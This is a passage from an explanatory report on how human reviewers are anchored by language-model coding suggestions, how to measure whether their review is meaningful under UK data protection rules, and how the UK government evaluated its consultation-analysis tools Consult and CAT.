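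But if her report also says that "most carers" get help from family, that is a claim about numbers, and the council can reasonably ask for a coded sample to support it.

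## Testing whether human review is meaningful

Blind coding shows how well a model codes. But in everyday use, a person usually sees the model's code before deciding whether to keep it, so an organisation also needs to know whether that person's review is useful. For some decisions about individuals, how UK law applies now depends on whether human review is meaningful.

### The legal test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (DUAA) rewrote UK data protection law on automated decisions, with effect from 5 February 2026. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, it replaced a general ban that had narrow exceptions with more permissive rules that rely on safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such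 as refusing them housing support, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" is automated decision-making) gives five criteria for meaningful involvement. The person should:

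- review the decision at a point where the review can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The person should meet these criteria for every decision about an individual, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of what the person did.

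The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's list of planned guidance, *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November, and no final version appears to be public as of early December.

Most research analysis falls outside these rules, because they cover only significant decisions about a particular person. The carers report describes carers in general and is not used to make decisions about any one of them. If the council used the model's codes to choose which carers get home-care support, the rules could apply, and a manager who read 40 of 1,200 codes would not have been involved enough. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), police forces and intelligence services have their own similar provisions.

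Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to allow effective human oversight. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

A research team can borrow the ICO's criteria even where the law does not apply. But the criteria mostly describe the reviewer's position, and someone with training, authority and all the relevant data can still approve whatever the software proposes. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its work on recruitment, warns against this kind of "rubber stamp". To detect one, a team has to compare the reviewer's decisions with the model's and check whether they differ where the model is wrong.

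### How suggestions change people's codes

The most direct evidence on anchoring in text coding comes from a preregistered experiment, one whose hypotheses the researchers recorded in advance. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited online workers to label short extracts from community conversations. The main set was 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about health and vaccination during the pandemic, with 20 possible labels. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

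The figures here come from the preprint, which reports 410 participants and more than 7,000 annotations. The version that Schroeder and colleagues published in July 2025 reports 350 participants. Most people labelled 20 quotes, and 350 people labelling 20 each would produce 7,000 annotations, so the preprint's count may include people who finished only part of the task.

| New York quotes | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
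|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled *basing decisions on data* | 4 | 19 |

The people given suggestions also had to rate them, which may explain the extra time they took, but the expected gain in speed did not appear. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They were about as likely as the unaided group to pass simple test questions, so they had not stopped paying attention.

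GPT-4's F1 score rose because the people's labels changed, while its own labels were the same in both columns. A team that has people review a model's codes, and then measures the model's accuracy against the reviewed codes, will therefore overestimate that accuracy. Agreement between reviewers is inflated in the same way. When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the share of those labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%. This agreement came partly from five people seeing the same suggestion, so it is weaker evidence of a clear codebook than agreement normally is.

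The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about New Yorkers. *Basing decisions on data* was the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination without the suggestions, but tied for second most common with them.

The unaided labels were not necessarily right, since the workers agreed only moderately with one another and GPT-4 may have pointed out some labels they had overlooked. But this can't explain the whole shift. Another group saw suggestions from a different model, Llama 3.1, and moved towards its labels, raising Llama's F1 from 0.44 to 0.79. The two models' labels matched with an F1 of only 0.62, so the two groups can't always both have been moving towards the correct labels.

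Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that online workers may be easier to sway than people who know the subject. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, suggests that expertise gives limited protection. Four policy experts assigned topics to the paragraphs of four hour-long interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert worked on one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's suggestions. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them, and it rose for all four interviews.

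Unlike the online workers, the experts became much faster, going from 96 to 225 words per minute. The final speed is roughly that at which adults read silently, so it leaves little time to consider 20 topics for each paragraph. These figures exclude one expert, whom interruptions had slowed down.

In an earlier stage, the experts had drawn up the topics themselves. The pair who worked unaided produced a joint list of 27, and the pair who saw the model's list produced 12. That gap overstates the effect of seeing the model's list, because the pairs combined their individual lists differently. The unaided pair kept every topic from their lists of 14 and 21, counting the 8 they shared once. The other pair had found 14 and 12, with 6 in common, so the same method would have given them 20, but they cut the list further. With only two people on each side, reading different interviews, the counts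 alone are weak evidence.

How the experts used the lists is more informative. The pair with suggestions mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and added few of their own. All four experts agreed on a final list of 20 topics, 5 of which were entirely missing from the model's list. One of these, policing and surveillance, covered only 6% of the text, but the experts insisted on keeping it. A reviewer who starts from the model's list is unlikely to notice such an omission, because nothing on the screen points to the missing topic.

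### Which errors reviewers catch

Neither study could measure how often suggestions misled people, because interviews like these have no agreed answers. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with agreed answers. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions presented as correct "according to the AI". The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors modelled on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work. Each person checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and these contained four errors.

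People handled about two-thirds of these seven correctly. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57%.

How often people caught an error depended mostly on the type of error. They caught 82% of misspelt figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% when recognising the error required applying the definitions in the instructions. Coding has the same range of errors. Most reviewers would notice the code *waiting on the phone* beside a remark about a daughter's help, but fewer would notice that a carer who "said fine" really had been fine.

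About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Whether the first three tables were all correct or all wrong made no difference, so a short demonstration of a tool's mistakes may do little to make reviewers more alert.

### Four ways to measure a review

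The simplest measure is how long reviewers spend on each item. Very short times indicate careless review, since nobody can read a 60-word passage in two seconds, but longer times are much less informative. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, and just as long on the items they misjudged as on those they got right. Published review times, such as those for the UK government's tool Consult, can therefore rule out the most careless reviewing but can't show that the reviewing was good.

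The override rate shows how often a reviewer changes codes, but the team needs to plant errors to find out whether she changes the right ones. Suppose the team has 400 replies whose correct codes people have already settled by blind coding. A colleague keeps 360 of these codes and replaces 40 with wrong ones. Two reviewers then check all 400. The results are invented.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
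|---|---|---|
| Codes changed | 44 | 44 |
| Override rate | 11% | 11% |
| Planted errors caught | 26 of 40 (65%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Correct codes changed | 18 of 360 (5%) | 40 of 360 (11%) |
| d-prime | 2.0 | About 0 |
| Wrong codes after the review | 32 | 76 |

Both reviewers have the same override rate, but Reviewer B's changes left more errors than there were before her review. The last row adds the errors each reviewer missed to the correct codes she made wrong, assuming that she replaced every error she caught with the right code.

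D-prime combines the two rates into one number. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from background noise. The theory assumes that every code gives the reviewer some sense that it is wrong, and that this sense is stronger on average for codes that really are wrong. D-prime is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

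d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct codes changed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher shares become positive, and lower shares become negative. For Reviewer A, z(65%) is 0.39 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d-prime is 0.39 + 1.64, or about 2.0. For Reviewer B, d-prime is −1.28 + 1.22, or about −0.1. A value near 0 means the reviewer changes right and wrong codes at about the same rate, as she would if she chose which codes to change at random.

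D-prime separates the ability to spot errors from the willingness to change codes. A Reviewer C who can tell right from wrong codes as well as A, but changes a code at the slightest doubt, might catch 35 of the 40 errors and also change 72 correct codes, which again gives a d-prime of about 2.0. A team that counted only the errors caught would prefer her, yet her review would leave 77 wrong codes, more than B's would. The team should therefore report both rates along with d-prime.

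Even Reviewer A only reduces the number of wrong codes from 40 to 32. She would make a more accurate model's output worse. If only 8 of the 400 codes were wrong, then at the same rates she would correct about 5 and introduce about 20 new errors. Her review improves the data only if the model gets more than about 7% of the codes wrong. For a more accurate model, the team could have a second person confirm every change before it takes effect.

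These results depend on how the team sets up the test. If all the planted errors are as obvious as a misspelt number, a poor reviewer will get a high score, so the colleague should copy mistakes that the model made in the blind sample. Planting errors in one code out of ten may also make reviewers more alert than they would be with a model that is wrong once in fifty codes. Forty errors give only a rough result, since Reviewer A's true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 78%. The colleague must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them afterwards, or some will end up in the report.

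Planted errors don't work where nobody can say which code is wrong, as with most themes. The team can still measure how strongly the model's suggestions influence the reviewer by hiding them for a random sample of passages. Suppose the reviewer codes 100 passages without suggestions and matches the model on 70, then reviews 300 with suggestions and keeps 276, or 92%. The gap of 22 percentage points, give or take about 10, is the effect of seeing the suggestion. This test is a small version of the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. It doesn't show whether the influence is harmful, but it gives the team a reason not to take the 92% as proof of the model's quality.

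### What might make reviewers more careful

Some simple remedies have already failed in these experiments. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, telling people that the suggestions came from AI made no notable difference to how many they accepted. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for finishing among the most accurate tenth, which had no meaningful effect. The bonus was only 75 pence, so a larger one might work, but no bonus would help people catch errors they don't understand.

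If people make a judgment before seeing a model's output, the output can't influence that first judgment. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts in several languages reveal about their writers, had people label more than 10,000 texts before they saw the model's labels. They then reconsidered a set of disagreements and found that the model had caught some cases they had missed, such as an Italian writer's complaint that a dish did not look vegetarian.

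This shows that a team can keep its coders independent and still benefit from the model, but without a comparison group that saw the model's labels first, we can't tell how much coding independently first improved the final labels. Coders may also change their labels too readily when they see that the model's labels differ. If the software saves each coder's first and final labels, the team can count how often coders switch to the model's label, and have someone who has seen neither label judge a sample of the switched items.

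This order saves no time, and the researchers interviewed by Puranik and colleagues liked a similar arrangement least. Judging first on only a random tenth of the passages takes less time, but it protects only that tenth from anchoring.

**Prompts to reflect.** A tool can ask the reviewer to consider why a code might be wrong before she accepts it. This remedy has the best experimental support of the four, from the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues on writing tasks. But nobody appears to have tested prompts such as MindCoder's on long coding jobs, where reviewers may give the hundredth prompt less thought than the first.

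Besides frustrating users, the extra effort can bias them if accepting a code and rejecting it don't take equal work. When Beck and colleagues required people to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though a fuller statistical analysis found no difference. If an audit trail requires a reason only for changed codes, it creates the same imbalance, which is another reason to ask about a sample of accepted codes too. The prompts should also be rare enough for people to answer them properly.

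**Rotating reviewers** brings in people who have not yet got used to the model's mistakes, and several reviewers are less likely to share one person's blind spots. The attitudes that Beck and colleagues measured support the second argument. If reviewers differ in how readily they accept AI output, a team that relies on one enthusiast will miss more errors than one that also includes a sceptic. But none of these studies tested rotation, and ten tables are too few to show whether people become careless after several hours.

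Rotating reviewers has a drawback in interview research, because the researcher who heard a carer say "fine" in a flat voice knows something that the next reviewer doesn't. The analysts interviewed by Kirsten and colleagues already feared losing touch with their data. Rotation suits short survey replies better, because each reply makes sense on its own. If software assigns the replies at random, the team can also compare reviewers' override rates fairly, since each reviewer will get a similar mix.

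**Reviewing fewer items more closely.** In the time it takes to review 400 codes at 20 seconds each, Reviewer A could review 133 codes at a minute each. Suppose the extra time lets her catch 90% of the errors in those codes and change only 2% of the correct ones.

| Reviewer A's method | Errors corrected | Correct codes spoiled | Wrong codes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 codes, 20 seconds each | 26 | 18 | 32 |
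| A random 133, a minute each | 12 | 2 | 30 |
| 133 that contain half the errors, a minute each | 18 | 2 | 24 |

Checking a random third corrects fewer than half as many errors but leaves slightly better data, because she wrongly changes so few correct codes. The result improves if the team can tell where errors are likely, for example because two models coded a passage differently or because a particular code proved unreliable in earlier checks.

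The assumption that more time makes people more accurate is weak. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time taken and accuracy. After they adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, people who took longer caught more errors but also changed more correct figures. Nobody in the experiment was told to slow down, so the slower people may have been more conscientious. A team can test the assumption by giving the same reviewer two sets of planted errors, one to review quickly and one to review slowly.

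Analysts may also be uneasy about signing a report when nobody has read two-thirds of its codes. If the report describes carers in general, the team can address this by stating how many codes it checked and how many were wrong. Under the ICO's draft, this is not enough for a significant decision about an individual carer, because no human has been involved in her case if nobody checked her code.

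## AI analysis of public consultations in the UK government

Government departments also have to decide how many of a model's codes people should check, and they often have far more text to analyse. The UK government runs around 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. To speed up the analysis, the Incubator for AI, a technical team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, built a tool called Consult. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's first live use, on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers.

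### From responses to themes

The consultation closed in February 2025 with 2,207 responses, 94% of them from individuals. The Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* explains that officials used Consult to save staff time and avoid paying an outside firm. They removed personal details before sharing the responses.

*Consult*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's public transparency record for the tool, describes how it analyses responses. A language model, GPT-4o at the time, adds background to each question and sorts the responses by whether they agree with the proposal. It lists the themes in each batch of responses, merges similar ones, and rewords the results so that they don't take a side. Once officials approve the themes, the model assigns them to each response and gives a reason. Officials can then correct the assignments.

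Four Scottish officials signed off the themes. For each question, they read Consult's short list of themes, a longer list from before the final merging, and some example responses. They discussed changes, an engineer updated the themes, and they repeated this until everyone agreed. For instance, they split Consult's single theme for all protected characteristics into one for each characteristic. In making these changes, the officials could use information the model lacked about the decisions the analysis had to inform.

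The officials also found sign-off exhausting. Each round was as hard as the one before, and every change produced new versions of several documents. They feared that the themes had to be perfect because nobody could edit them later. At first they saw only three example responses per theme, too few to judge whether it was sound, so the engineers raised the number to ten. Makinson and colleagues concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations, though they noted that drawing up themes by hand is tiring too.

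### What the officials changed

Six officials then divided up the responses and checked every one. The screen showed each response beside the themes Consult had assigned, and officials could tick or untick themes before saving. They left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and the median check took 23 seconds. Consult's average F1 score, which penalises both missed and extra themes, was 0.76 when measured against the officials' final version.

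Makinson and colleagues describe the two rankings of themes as nearly identical. They argue that policy depends more on which themes are most common than on exact counts. Depending on the question, themes moved by 0.4 to 1.25 places on average, although on four of the six questions one theme moved four or five places. Their example is question 2, where no theme moved more than one place. These were its three most common themes:

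| Theme | Responses, according to Consult | Responses, after the officials' check |
|---|---|---|
| A | 318 | 250 |
| B | 277 | 329 |
| C | 109 | 142 |

The same three themes lead both lists, but the first two swapped places. Theme A led by 41 responses in Consult's list, and theme B led by 79 after the check. A minister who read only Consult's version would have seen a different main concern. The rankings changed less on this question than on any other.

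Theme A accounted for more than half of the removals on question 2, and theme B for nearly a third of the additions. Officials might therefore get most of the benefit from a much smaller check. They could review a sample, find the few themes where the model's assignments differ from their own, rewrite those definitions and rerun the assignment. Makinson and colleagues propose trying something similar during sign-off.

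Themes missing from the list were a harder problem, and Consult rarely detected them. It could label a response "Other" if the response raised something outside the list, and did so 47 times, while officials used the label 793 times. Some of the officials' labels did reflect missing themes, but officials also used "Other" for generally negative comments, or by mistake when they overlooked an existing theme.

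When the officials went back to these responses, they often found that Consult's original long list had covered them, but the relevant themes had been lost during merging or at sign-off. The officials concluded that they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less. That makes sense for the lost themes, but not for the split into separate protected characteristics, which made the analysis more useful. It would help if the tool listed every dropped theme, with the number of responses each would have covered.

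The officials did not want to check every response next time. They were also uneasy about relying on the output with no human checks.

### What a score of 0.76 measures

The officials produced their version by editing Consult's, so the score depends partly on how willing they were to make changes. If they had clicked "save" on every response without reading it, Consult would have scored 1. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4 scored much higher when coders saw its labels first. The officials knew their subject better than those coders did, so the effect may have been smaller, but Consult would probably have scored below 0.76 against officials who had not seen its labels.

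The officials generally had time to read the responses, and their review times don't suggest careless clicking. Checks of under five seconds were on responses averaging 12 words, and checks of over a minute were on responses averaging 138 words. It is less clear whether the officials had time to compare each response with a list of 10 to 18 themes and spot one that Consult had missed.

Makinson and colleagues compare the 0.76 with a score of 0.81 between two human reviewers in an earlier evaluation, and describe Consult as only slightly behind. But the earlier reviewers worked on a different consultation with different themes, and people agree much more easily on some themes than on others. The earlier evaluation seems to be the November 2024 test in the transparency record, since both report that two people chose identical themes 62% of the time. In that test, two policy advisers each labelled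 600 responses, apparently without seeing Consult's labels. If so, the comparison makes Consult look better than it should, because the advisers worked independently while the reviewers behind the 0.76 started from the tool's answer.

The November test was a fairer comparison, and Consult did worse than the two advisers. A senior adviser decided the correct themes, which Consult matched 62% of the time and the two advisers matched 70–73% of the time. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considers Consult comparable to one of the advisers, but a gap of eight points on 600 responses is unlikely to be chance. The advisers did make procedural errors, such as skipping a response, in about 2.4% of cases, while Consult made none. A current model might well close the gap, but the department would have to repeat the test to find out.

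### Water and disability benefits

Consult's best-known use was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The tool's F1 scores against two groups of reviewers were 0.79 and 0.82, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

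About 96% of the 50,114 responses to the Independent Water Commission came through organised campaigns, according to its summary of responses (2025). Two of the campaigns, with 4,146 responses, did not follow the questionnaire, so the commission considered them separately. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. For the other responses, the commission compared the tool with human reviewers on a sample. At 23 seconds per check, the typical time in Scotland, 22 hours would allow about 3,400 checks. Members of the public who filled in the form may therefore not have had a human reader, unlike the organisations that sent long submissions.

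The UK government also reports that Consult agreed with one or both groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. However, Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. If any two of three equally good coders chose the same themes 55% of the time, each coder would match at least one of the other two between 55% and 78% of the time, depending on how often all three agreed. This difference in counting could therefore explain much of the gap, but not all of it.

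The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger test on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits. In the first phase, two people separately reviewed Consult's themes for each of 17,000 responses. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes. In the second phase, another 70,738 responses had one reviewer each.

| Comparison | Identical themes | F1 |
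|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers with each other (first phase) | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult with one reviewer (second phase) | 73% | 0.816 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. However, this design tends to favour the tool, because both reviewers started from its labels. Each reviewer's version differs from Consult's only where that reviewer made changes, but the two reviewers' versions can differ wherever either of them made changes. For example, if a poor tool got many themes wrong and two reviewers each corrected a different quarter of all responses, the tool would match each reviewer on 75% of responses, while the reviewers would match each other on only 50%.

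If both reviewers had spotted the same errors and corrected them in the same way, they would have agreed with each other more than with Consult. The result suggests that they often made different changes. That could mean Consult made few clear errors, or that the reviewers missed them. Planting deliberate errors in Consult's labels would have helped to show which. The water figures have the same weakness if those reviewers also worked from Consult's labels, as the word "checking" suggests.

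The evaluation reports how Consult compared with each of two reviewers, and how the reviewers compared with each other, within a single phase only for some extra responses collected by a campaign. On those responses, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls this encouraging but does not explain why the score nearly doubled. Clearer themes, different reviewers, or reviewers who made fewer changes could have caused the rise.

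### A blind comparison

The Department for Transport developed its own AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for AI. CAT uses Google's Gemini models to analyse each response several times and assigns a theme only if a majority of the runs agree. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports a blind test and a live pilot.

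In the blind test, people coded responses to 11 questions without seeing the tool's output. Departmental researchers coded the responses to three questions from a public call for ideas on transport strategy. Paid online participants answered the other eight questions, and three trained online workers decided the correct themes by majority vote. In the live pilot, social researchers corrected the tool's themes for 720 responses to seven questions. "Agreement" in the table counts themes that the tool and the human coders both left out as well as those they both chose, so it is high almost automatically. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the themes in the same order.

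| Questions | Responses | F1 | Precision | Recall | Agreement | Kappa | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blind, all 11** | 9,098 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 93% | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Transport strategy, Q31 | 200 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 94% | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Transport strategy, Q38 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 97% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Transport strategy, Q48 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 89% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
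| Online survey A, Q1 | 995 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 96% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Online survey A, Q2 | 992 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 94% | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Online survey A, Q3 | 950 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 93% | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Online survey A, Q4 | 959 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 91% | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Online survey A, Q5 | 990 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 91% | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Online survey B, Q1 | 1,204 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 93% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
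| Online survey B, Q2 | 1,204 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Online survey B, Q3 | 1,204 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 93% | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| **Live pilot, all 7** | 720 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 98% | 0.91 | Not given |

Most of the rise from 0.75 to 0.93 is in precision. In the blind test, the tool assigned many themes that people had not chosen, while in the pilot the researchers removed very few. We would expect this if reviewers who see the tool's labels tend to leave plausible ones alone, though clearer themes could have the same effect. Seeing the labels can't explain the whole rise, because the questions, coders and themes all differed.

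The Department for Transport describes the tool as comparable to human experts. It compared agreement, measured by kappa, on ten questions, but eight of these comparisons used the online workers, whose kappa with one another was only 0.34 to 0.54. The tool's kappa with those workers was slightly higher, at 0.37 to 0.56. On the one question that two departmental researchers coded separately, their kappa with each other was 0.77, while the tool's was 0.60. That comparison used just 50 responses, so it is weak evidence, but it is the closest to what a department would do without the tool.

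CAT also had to generate its own themes. In the blind test, it found 124 (75%) of the 165 themes that people had found, with a range of 57% to 85% across questions. Half of CAT's themes matched none of theirs. The department did not establish whether people had missed these themes or thought them minor, or whether the model had invented them. In the live pilots, 90% of the themes that people finally approved were already in CAT's first list.

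### Who gets checked, and for what

People who use CAT must review its themes, but they don't have to check which responses it assigned to each theme. The Department for Transport argues that staff time is scarce and is better used settling the themes and interpreting the results. It also points out that people choose whether to answer a consultation, so exact percentages are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. In its internal guidance, the department prefers "a dominant view was" to "47% of respondents felt". This is a good reason to tolerate small errors in the counts, provided they don't change which view is dominant.

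For the theme review, staff use a calculator to estimate how many responses they should read. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each in at least 5% of responses, the result is 120. A random sample of that size has only a 0.2% chance of missing a theme found in 5% of responses, but a 30% chance of missing one found in 1%. In a live consultation on driving tests, which averaged 25,600 responses per question, a theme found in 1% of responses would represent 256 people. CAT therefore searches separately for rare themes, which staff also review.

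The department also relies on the confidence intervals that CAT shows beside each percentage. CAT calculates these by repeatedly resampling its own output, so they don't account for its mistakes. If CAT found a theme in 20% of 25,600 responses where people would have found it in 16%, the interval would run from about 19.5% to 20.5%, well above the correct figure. To correct the estimate, people would need to code a sample blind, as in the carers survey.

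The department checked whether the tool was less accurate for some groups. It used the 3,612 responses in online survey B and tested whether the F1 score varied with the writer's age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or main language. Together, these characteristics explained almost none of the variation in the score. Scores were about 3 percentage points higher for Asian and mixed ethnic groups than for white respondents, and 1 point lower for people whose main language was not English, with a margin of about 4 points either way.

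This makes a large difference in accuracy unlikely among people like those in the survey. But the respondents had signed up to an online research platform, only 11 were 70 or over, and only 7 had no formal qualifications. The test did not cover how the tool finds themes. Equal F1 scores could also hide a problem with one theme, such as help that older people mention less directly. In the benefits consultation, Consult scored 0.819 for disabled people and 0.815 for others, but the reviewers had seen Consult's labels and may have missed the same errors for both groups.

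### What the public agreed to

Nesta, a research and innovation foundation, worked with the Incubator for AI to ask the public about Consult. For Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025), 144 people learned about the tool and discussed it in small groups. Afterwards, 60% felt positive about its use and 18% felt negative. They were less sure about the risks. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports that 42% were comfortable with them and 34% were not.

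When participants were asked to choose up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight. They thought the amount of checking should depend on how important the decision was. More than three-quarters still worried about manipulation of the model after hearing how the developers planned to address it. The Department for Transport is testing its own tool for one form of manipulation, in which a response is written to influence the model's analysis. Some participants also disliked relying on a US company, and the Incubator for AI replied that it was testing other models.

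These people supported a tool with plenty of human checking, and one praised "the constant checking of it". Nesta says the developers would need a new assessment if they removed human approval of the themes. Officials asked to end the checking of individual responses, but Nesta doesn't include that in its examples of changes that would require a new assessment.

The wider public is more doubtful about government AI. In a national poll for Nesta, 40% trusted the public sector to use it responsibly. Peach's *Giving the public a seat at the table on AI decision* reports that 41% saw it as "dangerous or unproven" and 29% as transformative. At the start of the Consult sessions, only 34% of participants trusted public bodies to use AI responsibly, and this rose to 45% by the end. They were judging one tool after a briefing, so people who learn from a footnote that a model sorted their response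 may not be as supportive.

People outside government appear to have published little criticism of the evaluations, and the teams that built the two tools also evaluated them. Highways Magazine did contrast CAT's projected savings of up to £4 million a year with earlier research in which many people expected such efficiencies to lead to job losses.

### Which requirements survived

| Requirement | What happened | Who decided |
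|---|---|---|
| Officials approve the themes | Kept for both tools, despite the effort | The teams that built the tools |
| A person checks every response | Done in Scotland; optional for CAT, to save staff time | Scottish policy team; Department for Transport's AI team |
| The tool flags missing themes | Consult rarely did so in Scotland, and did not have the option in the benefits test | Incubator for AI |
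| People code a sample blind | Done for CAT before live use; not done in Consult's Scottish or benefits evaluations | The teams that built the tools |
| The public can see how the tool works | Consult has a transparency record and open-source code; CAT's record was still forthcoming in December 2025 | The two departments |

Requiring less human review can make it more important that the tool can report missing themes. In the benefits test, only the human reviewers could choose "None of the above", and they did so for 4.5% of responses. Relying on reviewers alone to spot missing themes works while they read thousands of responses, but if they read only a small sample, a missing theme may go unnoticed.

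Consult's transparency record also needs updating. The May 2025 version lists the tool as "pre-deployment" with a few test users, although the Scottish evaluation had come out two months earlier. Under "model version" it gives the version of the interface that connects to GPT-4o, so readers can't tell which version of GPT-4o analysed the responses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledges legal concerns about ensuring that all responses are "appropriately read and considered". The question of whether a model's reading is enough did not arise in Scotland, where a person read every response, but it will in any large consultation where people check only a sample.

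In July 2026, the UK government's *Consult* (2026) announced that the tool would be rolled out fully across government in 2027, with a waiting list until then. By September, the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* stated that the team was not accepting new consultations while it tested the tool on a few live ones. For each question in those tests, an official could code 200 responses before seeing Consult's themes, which would take three hours and 20 minutes at a minute per response.
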